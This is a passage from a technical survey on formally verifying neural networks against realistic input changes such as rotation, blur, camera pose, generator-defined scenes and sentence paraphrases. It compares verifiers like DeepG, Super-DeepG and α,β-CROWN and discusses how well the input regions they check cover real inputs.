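Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues (2026), in *veriFIRE*, used an exact layer to check an airborne wildfire detector from Elbit Systems. The network compares two 25 × 25 pixel infrared images, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, and returns a score. The researchers required that the score never fall below its starting value when the fire becomes up to twice as intense. Their layer computes the background plus s times the fire's pattern, so the only input is the intensity s, which ranges from 1 to 2.

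The verifier α,β-CROWN settled all 2,011 cases. It proved the property in 1,134 of them and found a counterexample in the other 877 (44%), meaning a stronger fire that receives a lower score than the original. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean a missed fire, because the score may still be above the alarm threshold. The property compares each intensity only with the starting one, so the score can rise and then partly fall back without violating it.

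### Why rotation is harder

Suppose the camera turns slightly and the post moves right by a fraction t of a pixel. Each new pixel is a blend of the old value and the value of its left neighbour, in the proportions 1 − t and t:

40  40  200 − 160t  200  200  40 + 160t  40

At t = 1, this is the shifted row that only a very large ε-box would contain. Every entry is linear in t, so a layer for this shift is also exact.

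The blending, called interpolation, is needed because a moved picture rarely lines up with the pixel grid. In two dimensions, the standard method blends four neighbours using weights such as (1 − s)(1 − t), where s is the vertical shift and t the horizontal shift. These weights contain the product st, which is not linear. In a rotation, s and t also depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, and they change at a different rate for each pixel. A pixel near the edge of the picture can pass over several neighbours within a few degrees, and its value may rise and fall as it does.

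Whole-pixel shifts avoid these difficulties because there are only finitely many. Mohapatra and colleagues ran the network on each one, which took about a second per image. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) relies on the same fact for blurring filters whose width is a whole number of pixels. But camera movement can shift an image by a fraction of a pixel, and checking shifts of 0 and 1 pixel doesn't verify the network's behavior at a shift of 0.5.

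### Two lines for every pixel

Balunović and colleagues' tool, DeepG, treats the whole transformation, interpolation included, as a single function of the angle. For each pixel it finds two straight lines, one that stays below the pixel's value throughout the range and one that stays above it. Their example follows one pixel of a handwritten digit, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, as the angle φ goes from 0 to π/4 radians, or 45°. DeepG finds the lower line in three steps:

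1. It rotates the picture by a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. It uses linear programming to find the line that stays below the samples and is as close to them as possible on average. The result is 1.07 − 0.9φ, which touches the first and last samples.
3. It corrects the line for the angles between and beyond the samples. At φ = 0, for example, the line is at 1.07, which is brighter than any pixel can be. DeepG calculates that the line is too high by about 0.08 at worst, adds a tolerance of 0.02, and lowers the line to 0.97 − 0.9φ.

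The proof depends on the third step, which uses a limit on how fast the gap between the pixel and the line can change. If that limit is 2 per radian, the gap can shrink by at most 0.02 within 0.01 radians of an angle that DeepG has checked. DeepG can therefore bound the gap at every angle in the range by checking enough of them.

The input region consists of every picture whose pixels all lie between their lines for some angle φ. It contains every rotated version of the photograph, so e(M) ⊆ S holds, but it also contains some pictures that no rotation produces. Because all the lines share the same φ, the pixels still have to change together. Horizontal lines would remove that link and turn the region back into a box, with a different width for each pixel.

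Balunović and colleagues compared sloping lines with horizontal ones on MNIST. For rotations of up to 30° either way, sloping lines gave proofs for 87.8% of the correctly classified images and horizontal lines for 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77% and 0%.

The space between a pixel's two lines affects the network like a little noise, which helps explain why the training method mattered when the researchers tried to prove that MNIST networks were robust to the two-pixel shifts. They could prove it for 12% of images after ordinary training, 46.5% when the training images included shifted copies, and 77% when training also included attacks inside an ε-box. So training on boxes can help prove robustness to shifts, even though a box is a poor description of a shift.

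### Cutting the range into pieces

A straight line can't closely follow a curve over a wide range, so linear bounds loosen as the range grows. Mohapatra and colleagues prove a further limit for verifiers that use linear bounds. If one pass of the verifier proves a property for a set of pictures, it also proves it for every weighted average of them. The average of an upright 1 and a 1 lying on its side is a grey cross. Over a wide enough range, such averages can belong to another class, and the proof fails if the network classifies them correctly.

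Verifiers therefore cut the range into pieces and prove each piece separately. The pieces together still cover every angle, so splitting only adds computing time, though it can add a lot. With bounds on each interpolation weight, Mohapatra and colleagues needed about 40,000 pieces for good results, and they reduced the work by letting many pieces share parts of the calculation. On a network for German traffic signs, they proved robustness up to an average of 31.5°, close to the 33.4° at which a search found errors. On a small CIFAR-10 network the two figures were 10.7° and 30.8°, so it is unknown whether the network classifies correctly between those angles.

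Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made DeepG's method fast enough to use many pieces. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, and aim to verify networks that detect the runway during landing. Their tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's linear programming with a formula. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, because otherwise it could move up, so the tool finds the best line through each sample and keeps the best one. It also checks a fixed grid of angles instead of refining the grid step by step, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

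*Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) takes the opposite approach, using horizontal lines and a very large number of pieces. Cohen and colleagues compared the methods on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with rotations of up to 10° in either direction. The network they used classifies 74 of the unrotated images correctly.

| Method | Width of each piece | Images proved | Seconds per image |
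|---|---|---|---|
| DeepG | 1° | 65 | 2,389.70 |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65 | 1.90 |
| Horizontal lines | 0.00002° | 23 | 44.40 |
| Horizontal lines | 0.000002° | 23 | 443.00 |

In the last row, dividing 20° into ten million pieces proves no more images than dividing it into one million. Horizontal lines do much better on networks trained to suit them. On one such MNIST network, horizontal lines and Super-DeepG both reached about 94%, but horizontal lines took 0.002 seconds per image, compared with 0.17 for Super-DeepG. The speed advantage over DeepG is partly due to hardware, since DeepG can't use a graphics processor.

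Splitting the rotation range into more pieces can also make up for rougher bounds. For rotations of up to 30° on MNIST, Super-DeepG proved 86 of 100 images with pieces of 6°. This matches DeepG's 87.8%, which excludes two misclassified images. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) replaces each straight line with several joined segments and proved 91 images, taking 28.3 seconds per image. With pieces of 1°, Super-DeepG proved all 98 images that the network classifies correctly, taking 0.40 seconds per image.

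Larger networks remain difficult to verify. Cohen and colleagues also tried a network from the 2024 verification competition that classifies images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The network had no special training for rotation, and they proved it robust to rotations of up to 5° for 18% of the images.

### Blur

A blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and the grid of weights is called a kernel. Duong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, describe how earlier methods, including one by Brückner and Lomuscio, turn this into a parameter. They choose a fixed blur and mix it with the original picture in proportions z and 1 − z. For a horizontal blur over three pixels, each pixel keeps a weight of 1 − 2z/3 and takes z/3 from the neighbour on either side. At z = 1, the row with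 the post becomes approximately

40  93  147  200  147  93  40

Every entry is linear in z, so this is another exact layer, but it covers only the blurs that someone chose. Mixing a horizontal blur with one at 45° smears the picture in both directions and doesn't produce a blur at 30°.

Duong and colleagues instead let every weight in the kernel vary separately, so one region can include all the angles in between. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* also covers such filters, as part of a wider class of changes that affect many inputs in a coordinated way.

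The freer region also includes changes that are not blurs. A real blur only moves light around, so its weights add up to 1. Duong and colleagues' example for angles from 0° to 45° has eleven weights, each between 0 and 1/5, with no condition on their sum. With all eleven at their maximum, an evenly lit area becomes more than twice as bright. A network that fails on such a picture may still handle every blur a moving camera can produce. When comparing methods, Duong and colleagues partly address this by counting only counterexamples that a learned measure of visual similarity places close to the original.

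*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* combines blur with noise of up to 0.04 per pixel, about ten brightness levels, because a vibrating camera produces both together. Its supplement gives results for 300 cases of horizontal blur. α,β-CROWN proved 56.3% of them with the fixed blur, 45% when the blur weights could vary separately, and 16.7% when noise was also added to every pixel. Most of the remaining cases had counterexamples rather than timing out. A good result for blur alone is therefore weak evidence about robustness to blur with noise.

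### A sensor's blur, replaced by a network

In the wildfire detector's images, a distant fire is smaller than a pixel, but the optics blur its light over a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The blur depends on where the fire lies within the pixel and on a number σ that varies between manufactured sensors. Refaeli and colleagues wanted to prove that the detector's score stays above the alarm threshold for every position, every plausible σ and every intensity in a given range.

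The sensor's manufacturer supplied a function for the blur, but it comes from a simulation and contains operations that verifiers don't support. The researchers trained a small network to imitate it and placed that network in front of the detector. The verifier then proved 548 cases, found 212 counterexamples and ran out of time on 1,251, with a limit of four hours each. (The description of the set-up mentions 1,698 cases, but the results add up to 2,011.)

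Even the 548 proofs cover only the blur network's imitation of the true picture. The imitation's errors were below the sensor's noise level on the training and validation data, but nobody has proved that this holds for every position, σ and intensity. Where the imitation is wrong, the true picture may lie outside the region, in which case the proof doesn't apply to it. A proven limit on the error would solve this, because the property could then allow each pixel to vary by that amount. Refaeli and colleagues plan to verify the blur network next.

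### Turning a picture and turning a camera

The formulas for rotation have a similar problem. Balunović and colleagues weight the four nearest pixels by multiplying horizontal and vertical closeness, while Mohapatra and colleagues weight them by straight-line distance. For a point a quarter of a pixel across and a quarter of a pixel up from the nearest pixel, the first method gives that pixel a weight of 56% and the furthest of the four 6%, while the second gives them 61% and zero. If the furthest pixel is white and the others are black, the results differ by 16 brightness levels, twice the width of the usual attack box. A deployed camera follows neither formula, and a proof about "rotation by up to 10°" with one doesn't carry over to the other.

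Rotation also brings areas into the frame that the photograph doesn't show. Mohapatra and colleagues fill the corners by extending the edge pixels, whereas a tilted camera would record more of the street.

Camera movement is even harder to model. When a car's camera moves sideways, nearby objects shift further across the image than distant ones, so shifting or rotating a whole stored photograph can't produce the new view. That requires a three-dimensional model of the scene. The transformation's parameters are then the camera's position and direction, together called its pose.

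*NNLander-VeriF* (2022) does this for a network that lands an aircraft using a camera. It uses perspective geometry to relate the aircraft's position to the image, and adds that relation to the network as extra layers. In the simplest camera model, an object's width in pixels is its real width times a constant, divided by its distance. With a constant of 1,000, a runway 45 metres wide covers 45 pixels from a kilometre away and 50 pixels from 900 metres. Dividing by distance makes the relation non-linear, as sine and cosine do for rotation.

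Such a region is useful because its limits are in metres. A proof can cover all positions within a stretch of the approach, as an argument about the aircraft's whole flight path requires. A proof about rotating one photograph is not tied to the aircraft's position in this way. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) addresses the reverse task, estimating the pose from the image.

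*Abstract Rendering* (2025) handles more detailed scenes, representing each as a large collection of soft coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. For a continuous range of camera poses, it carries bounds through each rendering step, from positions in the world to positions relative to the camera and then to pixels. The result includes a darkest and a brightest possible value for every pixel. It can be used to show, for example, that no object comes into view while the camera pans through a certain angle. However, if a verifier receives only the two bounding images, the region is a box again and no longer captures how the pixels vary together.

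All these proofs apply only to the modelled scene. Perspective determines where a runway's edges appear in the image, but not the tyre marks, wet patches or glare from a low sun. If the network relies on any of those, it may behave differently on the real approach in ways the proof does not rule out.

### How wide the range should be

Someone still has to choose the limits, and how useful the proof is depends on that choice. The blur property for the wildfire detector shows several ways to choose them. The fire's position ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 pixels from the centre of a pixel, which covers every possible position within the pixel. The range for σ comes from differences between manufactured sensors, and the upper limit on intensity comes from what the sensor can record.

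Refaeli and colleagues set the lower limit on intensity differently, by testing the detector and choosing an intensity that it already classified correctly. The property therefore only requires the detector to be consistent on fires of the strength it can usually detect. Requiring it to detect every fire that matters would need a limit based on the smallest fire the emergency services want to know about.

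Other studies report the widest range for which a proof succeeds. This is useful for comparing verifiers, but a wider range isn't always better. A 6 turned by 180° is a 9, so a network that gives the same answer from 0° to 180° must be wrong at one end. On the traffic-sign network, Mohapatra and colleagues proved robustness to hue changes averaging about 139°, enough to turn red into green. People might still recognise a speed limit with a green ring, but a sign's colour is part of its meaning, so a designer may not want the network to ignore it.

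*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes reliability requirements for machine vision. Its principle is that if people can still recognise an object after the image changes, the system should too. An engineer could show people increasingly blurred versions of a picture and end the range of blur at the point where their answers become unreliable. The limit would then be based on a measurement instead of an arbitrary choice, and the engineer would have a reason to stop before the right answer changes.

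A single limit on α for all photographs would still be a compromise, because halving the contrast does little harm to a bold sign at noon but may hide one photographed at dusk. Measuring the limit separately for each photograph would be more accurate but would require many more judgements. Human vision is also the wrong standard for some systems. For example, a detector meant to find fires too faint for people to notice needs a stricter standard.

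### Combined changes and changes without a parameter

Separate proofs for two kinds of change do not cover both changes combined. Suppose one proof covers rotations of up to 5° at normal brightness, and another covers brightness changes of up to 10% with no rotation. On a chart of angle against brightness, these proofs cover only two crossing lines. Neither proof applies to the rest of the rectangle around those lines, which contains the images changed in both angle and brightness.

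A verifier can cover the rectangle by using both parameters at once, but the number of pieces grows quickly. If each parameter needs 100 pieces, two need 10,000 and three need a million. Looser bounds add to the difficulty. Balunović and colleagues combined rotations of up to 5° on MNIST with scaling and contrast changes of up to 5% and a small change in brightness. They proved robustness for only 34% of images, but 100 random attempts per image found no errors, so the network may well be robust to this combination on the other images too.

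A region covers only the changes that its parameters describe. A proof over rotation, brightness and blur does not cover a raindrop on the lens, a sticker on a sign or a branch in front of it. Like a proof over an ε-box, it also does not cover any other photograph of the same object.

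## Images: using another network to say what a scene contains

The rule "if there is a stop sign ahead, brake" cannot be expressed as limits on a factor such as angle or brightness. Stop signs vary in size, position and wear, and nobody can define a picture of one in terms of pixels. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) point out in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who had such a definition could use it as the detector and would not need machine learning.

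Researchers have trained a second network to serve in place of a definition of what a scene contains. This network can be a generator, which produces pictures of the required kind as inputs to the network under test, or a detector, which determines whether the rule being verified applies to a given picture.

### A generator of runway pictures

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) verifies a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. The network takes an 8 × 16 pixel grey-scale picture from a camera on the wing and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. A fixed formula then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. But the network's input is 128 brightness values, and no formula specifies which combinations of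 values show this runway from, for example, three metres left of the centre line.

The researchers trained a generator g on 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator. It takes p, θ and two extra numbers, z₁ and z₂, and returns a picture. The extra numbers, called latent variables, are meant to cover whatever else differs between pictures taken at the same p and θ, such as how much of a painted dash is in view. The verifier then checks f ∘ g, which has four inputs instead of 128. For a small cell C of positions and headings, the property is

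for every (p, θ) in C and every z₁, z₂ from −0.8 to 0.8, the steering angle lies between φ₁ and φ₂.

The solver found the tightest φ₁ and φ₂ for each of 16,384 cells, and a further calculation showed which cells the aircraft could reach next. Chaining these steps proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, except from some starting points near the edge where it is heading outwards. It also proved that an aircraft starting within 10° of the right heading settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

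Here S is the set of pictures that g can produce, and M is the set that the camera can take. The proof leaves out any kind of picture that g never produces. One of the generators that Katz and colleagues tried produced only views between the dashes. A proof using it would have been valid but would not have covered the stretches where a dash is in view. They used a better generator with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, which they had trained to imitate a larger one.

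To measure coverage, Katz and colleagues used a solver to find, for each real picture, the closest picture g could produce. The worst match had the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't measure coverage of new pictures. The real pictures were the ones used for training, and all came from the same 200 metres of runway.

### Changes learned from pairs of photographs

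Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained a generator to alter a given photograph. Their data are pairs (x, x̃), where x̃ might show the same scene as x in fog or under different lighting. The region around x is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where z is a vector of latent variables and ‖z‖ is its length. They call one test of such a region the necessary subset property: for a real pair, S(x) must contain a picture within a distance δ of x̃. This is the inclusion e(M) ⊆ S with a tolerance. They prove that δ is small for pairs on which the training objective is low enough, but new pairs still need testing.

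The tests used CIFAR-10 pictures with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog, snow and blur. On pictures kept out of training, the mean squared error of the closest match averaged 0.005. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a typical error of about 18 brightness levels, more than twice the width of the usual attack box. The region therefore comes close to the real foggy picture but does not contain it.

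Wong and Kolter used randomized smoothing instead of a verifier. This method runs the classifier on thousands of randomly generated versions of x, takes a vote, and calculates how far z could move without changing the outcome. It only requires running the network, so it worked for a classifier 28 layers deep. Each certificate applies to the vote rather than to a single answer from the classifier, and has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

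With the strongest smoothing, Wong and Kolter certified 39.4% of test images at ε = 3.9, a radius that includes about half of the real corruptions. At ε = 10.2, which includes three-quarters, they certified none. The radius also determines which corruptions the certificate covers, but the number alone doesn't show which ones. They found that a radius of 5 leaves out fog, frost and snow, so the certificates at 3.9 mostly concern changes such as defocus blur and JPEG compression.

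### Emergency braking with physical latent variables

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give each latent variable a physical meaning, such as a lighting condition. An engineer can then read a range for z as a range of conditions and dispute it. Their generator, which they call a world model, has about 29,000 parameters for colour images.

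Their main example is a car approaching a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 picture, and another sets the brakes 20 times a second. A grid divides starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. The property for each cell is that the car stops short of the obstacle for every start in the cell and every permitted z at every step. The first row of the table shows a method that Cai, Fan and Bak published in 2025.

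| Generator | Method | Proved safe | Unsafe case found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generator, grey-scale | 2025 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Earlier generator, grey-scale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| World model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

Nearly all the undecided colour cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. Most of the unsafe cells result from the car's limited braking. With the benchmark's constants, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop. No controller could stop the car in time from about 32% of the grid.

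The property lets z change freely at every step, so the proof must also cover lighting that flickers 20 times a second, which makes the property harder to prove. The more serious limitation is that all the pictures come from a driving simulator. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the colour world model scored 0.823 on simulated pictures kept out of training, compared with 0.489 for the earlier colour generator. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects their generator to a camera.

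Network size is still a severe constraint. The colour results are for a distance-estimating network with 98,000 parameters. The benchmark's original network has 1.73 million and uses attention, which verifiers bound poorly. In about ten hours on a GPU, the method proved 120 cells with the small network and 10 with the original, although the original's distance estimates are more than twice as accurate.

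Better generators run into the same limit. The verification problem for the earlier colour generator, which has 3.86 million parameters, did not fit in the processor's memory. Diffusion models can produce much more realistic pictures, but they usually run a large network many times per picture, and a verifier would have to carry bounds through every run. The generators in these studies are simpler and produce a picture in one pass.

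### Starting partway through the network

A poor generator can also make a network look better than it is. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, give the case of a generator that cannot produce some attribute. If it cannot produce glasses, for example, verification may wrongly indicate that glasses don't affect a face classifier's output.

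Their method leaves the generator out of the proof. They split the network N into early layers, which turn a picture into features, and later layers, which turn features into an answer. An added invertible layer turns the features into a latent vector. Writing e for the early layers followed by this added layer, the property is

for every picture x with e(x) in Z, N(x) is an acceptable answer.

The region Z can be a path between the latent vectors of two photographs, such as front and side views of an object. It can also be a range along one latent variable trained to follow an attribute, or a box around one photograph's latent vector. The verifier converts Z back into features and checks only the later layers, so the early layers can be any depth. A generator is still useful for displaying counterexamples.

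The specification depends partly on the network being verified, a drawback that Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge. If the early layers encode an unusual pair of glasses in an unexpected way, the latent vector may fall outside Z, and the proof then omits a case that an engineer would want to know about. Nothing guarantees that Z captures the intended changes, so Hanspal and Lomuscio measure how well it does.

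### A detector inside the property

Xie and colleagues take the other approach. Let f be a driving network that answers "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate", and let d be a detector that answers "yes" if it finds a stop sign. The property is

for every picture x, if d(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

In their Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language, such a property has three parts: a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run, and a condition on the outputs. For the stop sign, the first part requires f and d to receive the same picture, the second runs both networks, and the third is the rule. The verifier looks for a picture on which d outputs "yes" and f does not decelerate.

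The rule needs two networks in one query. VNN-LIB did not allow this before version 2.0, so the researchers modified the Marabou solver to accept such queries. Xie and colleagues published a prototype, although Cordeiro and colleagues describe the language as having no implementation.

The same construction can restrict a property to realistic pictures. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does so poorly for inputs unlike its training data. The property can therefore be limited to pictures that the autoencoder reproduces to within some ε. In an experiment on MNIST, the counterexamples shown with this restriction resembled digits, while those found without it were often random noise.

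The full evaluation had 2,200 tasks on MNIST and German traffic signs, and the networks were tiny. In the traffic-sign version of the detector property, the images had 16 × 16 pixels, the classifier had three hidden layers of 12 neurons each, and the detector had three hidden layers of 5 neurons each. On MNIST, the tool found a counterexample in every task except one, which ran out of time. On traffic signs, it proved the detector property for every classifier and found counterexamples to the other two properties tested.

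Those proofs are probably worthless. Xie and colleagues believe the detectors failed to recognise their signs in such small pictures. If a detector never detects its sign, the rule never applies, and every classifier satisfies it.

### A true proof and a missed sign

This can happen even with a detector that usually works, as a small example shows. Suppose each picture has two scores between 0 and 1, where r measures how red the main object is and q measures how closely its outline matches an octagon. The detector answers "yes" when r + q is at least 1.4, and the controller brakes when r + q is at least 1.2. Any picture that reaches 1.4 also reaches 1.2, so the controller brakes whenever the detector answers "yes", and the property is true for every picture.

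| Picture | r | q | r + q | Detector | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stop sign | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | yes | brakes |
| Faded stop sign | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | no | brakes |
| Faded stop sign behind a branch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | no | does not brake |
| Red balloon | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes | brakes |

The car drives past the sign behind the branch. This doesn't contradict the proof, because S contains only the pictures that the detector accepts, and it rejects this one. The balloon is the opposite error: its picture is in S although the rule was never meant to cover it, so the proof guarantees that the car brakes for the balloon.

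Raising the detector's threshold shrinks S, and above 2, even a controller that never brakes passes. Running the detector on a few hundred labelled signs would reveal this problem, but a detector that misses one sign in fifty is much harder to notice.

When both networks miss a sign, the verifier reports no error. Two networks trained on the same photographs are likely to miss the same signs, so Xie and colleagues recommend training the detector on different data, preferably with a different architecture. That should reduce the number of signs both miss, though both may still miss faded signs if these are rare in both datasets.

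### Concepts from a vision-language model

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) uses CLIP to avoid training a detector for every concept. CLIP turns pictures and captions into vectors, and a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector of a caption that fits it. A specification can then compare concepts, for example by requiring that a picture classified as "truck" match "wheels" better than "ears".

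Checking this directly would require a verifier to handle all of CLIP's image network as well as the classifier. The researchers instead learned a linear translation from the classifier's features to CLIP's vectors. Let w be the 512 features that the classifier computes just before its last layer, Mw + b their translation, and u and v vectors of length one for "wheels" and "ears". The property becomes

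for every w in a box B, if "truck" has the highest score, then (Mw + b) · u > (Mw + b) · v.

The last layer of the classifier, ResNet18, is linear, so the whole problem is linear and a solver needs only seconds. But the solver analyzes only that layer, which has 5,120 weights, and treats the output of the earlier layers as given.

The experiment used photographs in ten classes, with human labels for 18 attributes such as wheels and ears. From these labels the researchers derived 522 comparisons that should hold, and they tried to verify only those that held for over 95% of the relevant training pictures. For B they first used a box enclosing the features of every picture that the classifier called a truck. They then divided the trucks into 11 groups, each with its own smaller box. The smaller boxes had milder violations, and a few had none, but each of those contained only one feature vector.

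Overall, the properties held only in small regions. Mangal and colleagues attribute many of the violations to feature vectors in B that no realistic picture produces.

The translated concepts also depend on the classifier's own features. CLIP classified one picture of a plane correctly, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. When CLIP's classifier was given the translated ResNet18 features, it also classified the picture as a ship. If the classifier's features leave something out, the specification can't detect the omission. Most of the concepts did well in tests on new pictures, but those tests measure averages, while the proof covers every vector in a box.

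### Whether the gap has only moved

All these methods are open to the objection that the second network has its own embedding gap. An engineer who can't say which pixel vectors show a stop sign also can't prove that a detector accepts all of them, or that a generator can produce all of them. The proof about the first network therefore depends on a second network that nobody has verified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that extends the approach to more kinds of generator, calls this an obvious limitation.

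The thesis replies that either result is useful, because a failed proof may reveal where the generator needs more training data and a successful one covers a large class of inputs. The point about failed proofs is stronger, since a person can look at the counterexample and decide which network is at fault, while a successful proof gives no counterexample to check.

Another reply is to measure the second network's errors. If a proof shows that f brakes whenever d answers "yes", then f can fail only on signs that d misses, so its failure rate is at most d's miss rate. Suppose d recognises all of 3,000 randomly chosen new signs. We can then be 95% confident that d misses at most 0.1% of signs from the same source and, because of the proof, the same limit applies to f's failure rate.

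However, testing f on the same 3,000 signs would support the same limit without a proof. The detector is worthwhile when many controllers share it, or when developers retrain one controller so often that repeated tests on the same signs lose their value. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators could supply reference detectors, which would suit this use. The proof also covers unusual pictures that d accepts but no test set contains. The proof doesn't help against an attacker who can alter a sign until d misses it.

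A generator's error rate has to be very low, because a proof about a moving vehicle depends on every picture during the run. The emergency-braking benchmark runs for 238 steps. If the generator failed to cover one picture in a thousand, and these failures were independent, about 21% of runs would include at least one picture outside the region. The car might still stop safely in those runs, but the proof would not guarantee it.

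The clearest benefit is that the specification is easier to read. An engineer can understand and question the rule "if the detector finds a stop sign, brake" without knowing anything about pixels, and can test the detector on a faded sign behind a branch.

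## Sentences: building input regions around paraphrases

Sentences are harder to cover than images because they are discrete. No sentence lies halfway between "Are you a robot?" and "Are you a person?", but a verifier's input region is continuous, so most of the vectors in it don't correspond to any sentence. The embedding function e is usually a sentence encoder, which is trained to map sentences with similar meanings to nearby vectors but has no inverse.

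Checking sentences one at a time would take far too long, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every sequence in the set. Proofs become practical only when the set has a compact description, such as a grammar. Researchers have therefore either limited the requirement to sentences they can describe exactly, or drawn a region around example sentences in the encoder's space.

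### Swapping words from a fixed list

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues limit the requirement to replacements of individual words. They give each word of a text a list of allowed replacements, and the property covers every text that can be made by choosing one entry from each list. Their main example is a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Each list contains at most eight of the word's close neighbours in a set of word vectors that keeps opposites far apart, and a language model removes replacements that would make the text implausible. Such swaps can fool an ordinary network. One classified a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

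M is now a finite set with an exact description, but it is still too large to enumerate. The median review has 10³¹ versions, about as many as a text in which 103 words have one alternative each. The embedding function looks up each word's vector in a table, so a program can compute, for each position, the smallest box that contains the vectors of all the allowed words. If a word and its two replacements have first coordinates of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the interval for that coordinate runs from 0.2 to 0.5. The program then carries these bounds through the network.

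The inclusion e(M) ⊆ S holds by construction, so a proof over the boxes covers every text on the lists. The boxes also contain vectors that belong to no word. To reduce this extra space, Jia and colleagues trained a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that boxes fit them better. Without this layer, they could get proofs for at most 52.2% of their development reviews.

The best network trained for robustness was proven robust to replacements on 74.2% of 1,000 test reviews. It remained correct on 75.0% when a search tried to find harmful replacements, so a better verifier could have added very little. With ordinary training, the same kind of network was proven robust on 0.1% and remained correct under the search on 7.9%. The robust network was less accurate on unmodified reviews, at 81% compared with 89% for the ordinarily trained one.

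The limitation is in M, because a list of replacements preserves the number and order of the words. "Are you a robot?" has four words and "Am I speaking with a person?" has six, so no set of replacements can turn one into the other. Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work. Longer lists would not solve this, and they would bring in words with the wrong meaning. When the researchers linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours in turn, 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

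Interval bounds also become too loose in deep networks. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that these bounds gave no usable result for BERT, a language encoder with about 110 million parameters. Later work on word replacements in large encoders mostly relies on randomized smoothing.

### From sentences to boxes

Casadio and colleagues chose the other approach, since a chatbot that must disclose what it is has to recognise rephrased questions too. They worked with two datasets:

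- R-U-A-Robot contains 6,800 sentences, half of them questions that a chatbot should answer by disclosing that it is not human. This half includes 680 ambiguous questions, which the researchers counted as positive to be on the safe side.
- The medical dataset contains 2,917 queries, 1,417 of which ask for medical advice.

In each case, a small classifier has to recognise the positive class so that the rest of the system can handle those queries separately. The negative class is everything else and has no shared meaning, so the researchers built regions only for the positive class.

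Casadio, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2023), in *ANTONIO*, had released a Python library for preparing such problems and passing them to verifiers. The later work uses it for a pipeline with six steps, shown here for the question "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?":

1. **Perturb.** A program makes variations of the question. It can change letters, as in "Are you a robt?", or words, as in "Can u tell me if you is a chatbot?" For complete rephrasings it uses a language model, either Polyjuice or Vicuna.
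2. **Embed.** The encoder Sentence-BERT turns the question and its variations into vectors. The classifiers take vectors of 30 numbers.
3. **Rotate.** A change of axes lines the vectors up with the directions in which they vary most. In two dimensions, a group of points that fills a strip 10 units long and 1 unit wide, lying at 45°, needs an upright box with an area of about 60. After rotation, the area is 10.
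4. **Enclose.** The region runs from the smallest to the largest value in each coordinate. This gives a hyper-rectangle, a box whose sides can have different lengths.
5. **Train.** At each training step, the program searches the box for a vector that the classifier handles badly and adjusts the weights to correct it.
6. **Verify.** A verifier tries to prove that the classifier assigns every vector in the box to the positive class.

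Casadio and colleagues call regions built from variations semantic and ε-boxes geometric.

The proof covers only the classifier, which has one hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,200 weights. It leaves out the encoder, which has at least 22 million parameters. With word-level changes, each region is built from seven sentences, the original and six variations. The inclusion e(M) ⊆ S is certain only for those seven. Whether the region also contains other people's phrasings of the same question depends on the encoder and can only be determined by testing.

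### Size in 30 dimensions

A geometric region with ε = 0.05 has sides of length 0.1, so its volume in 30 dimensions is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. With ε = 0.005, the sides are 0.01 and the volume is 10⁻⁶⁰. Making the box one-tenth as wide therefore divides its volume by 10³⁰.

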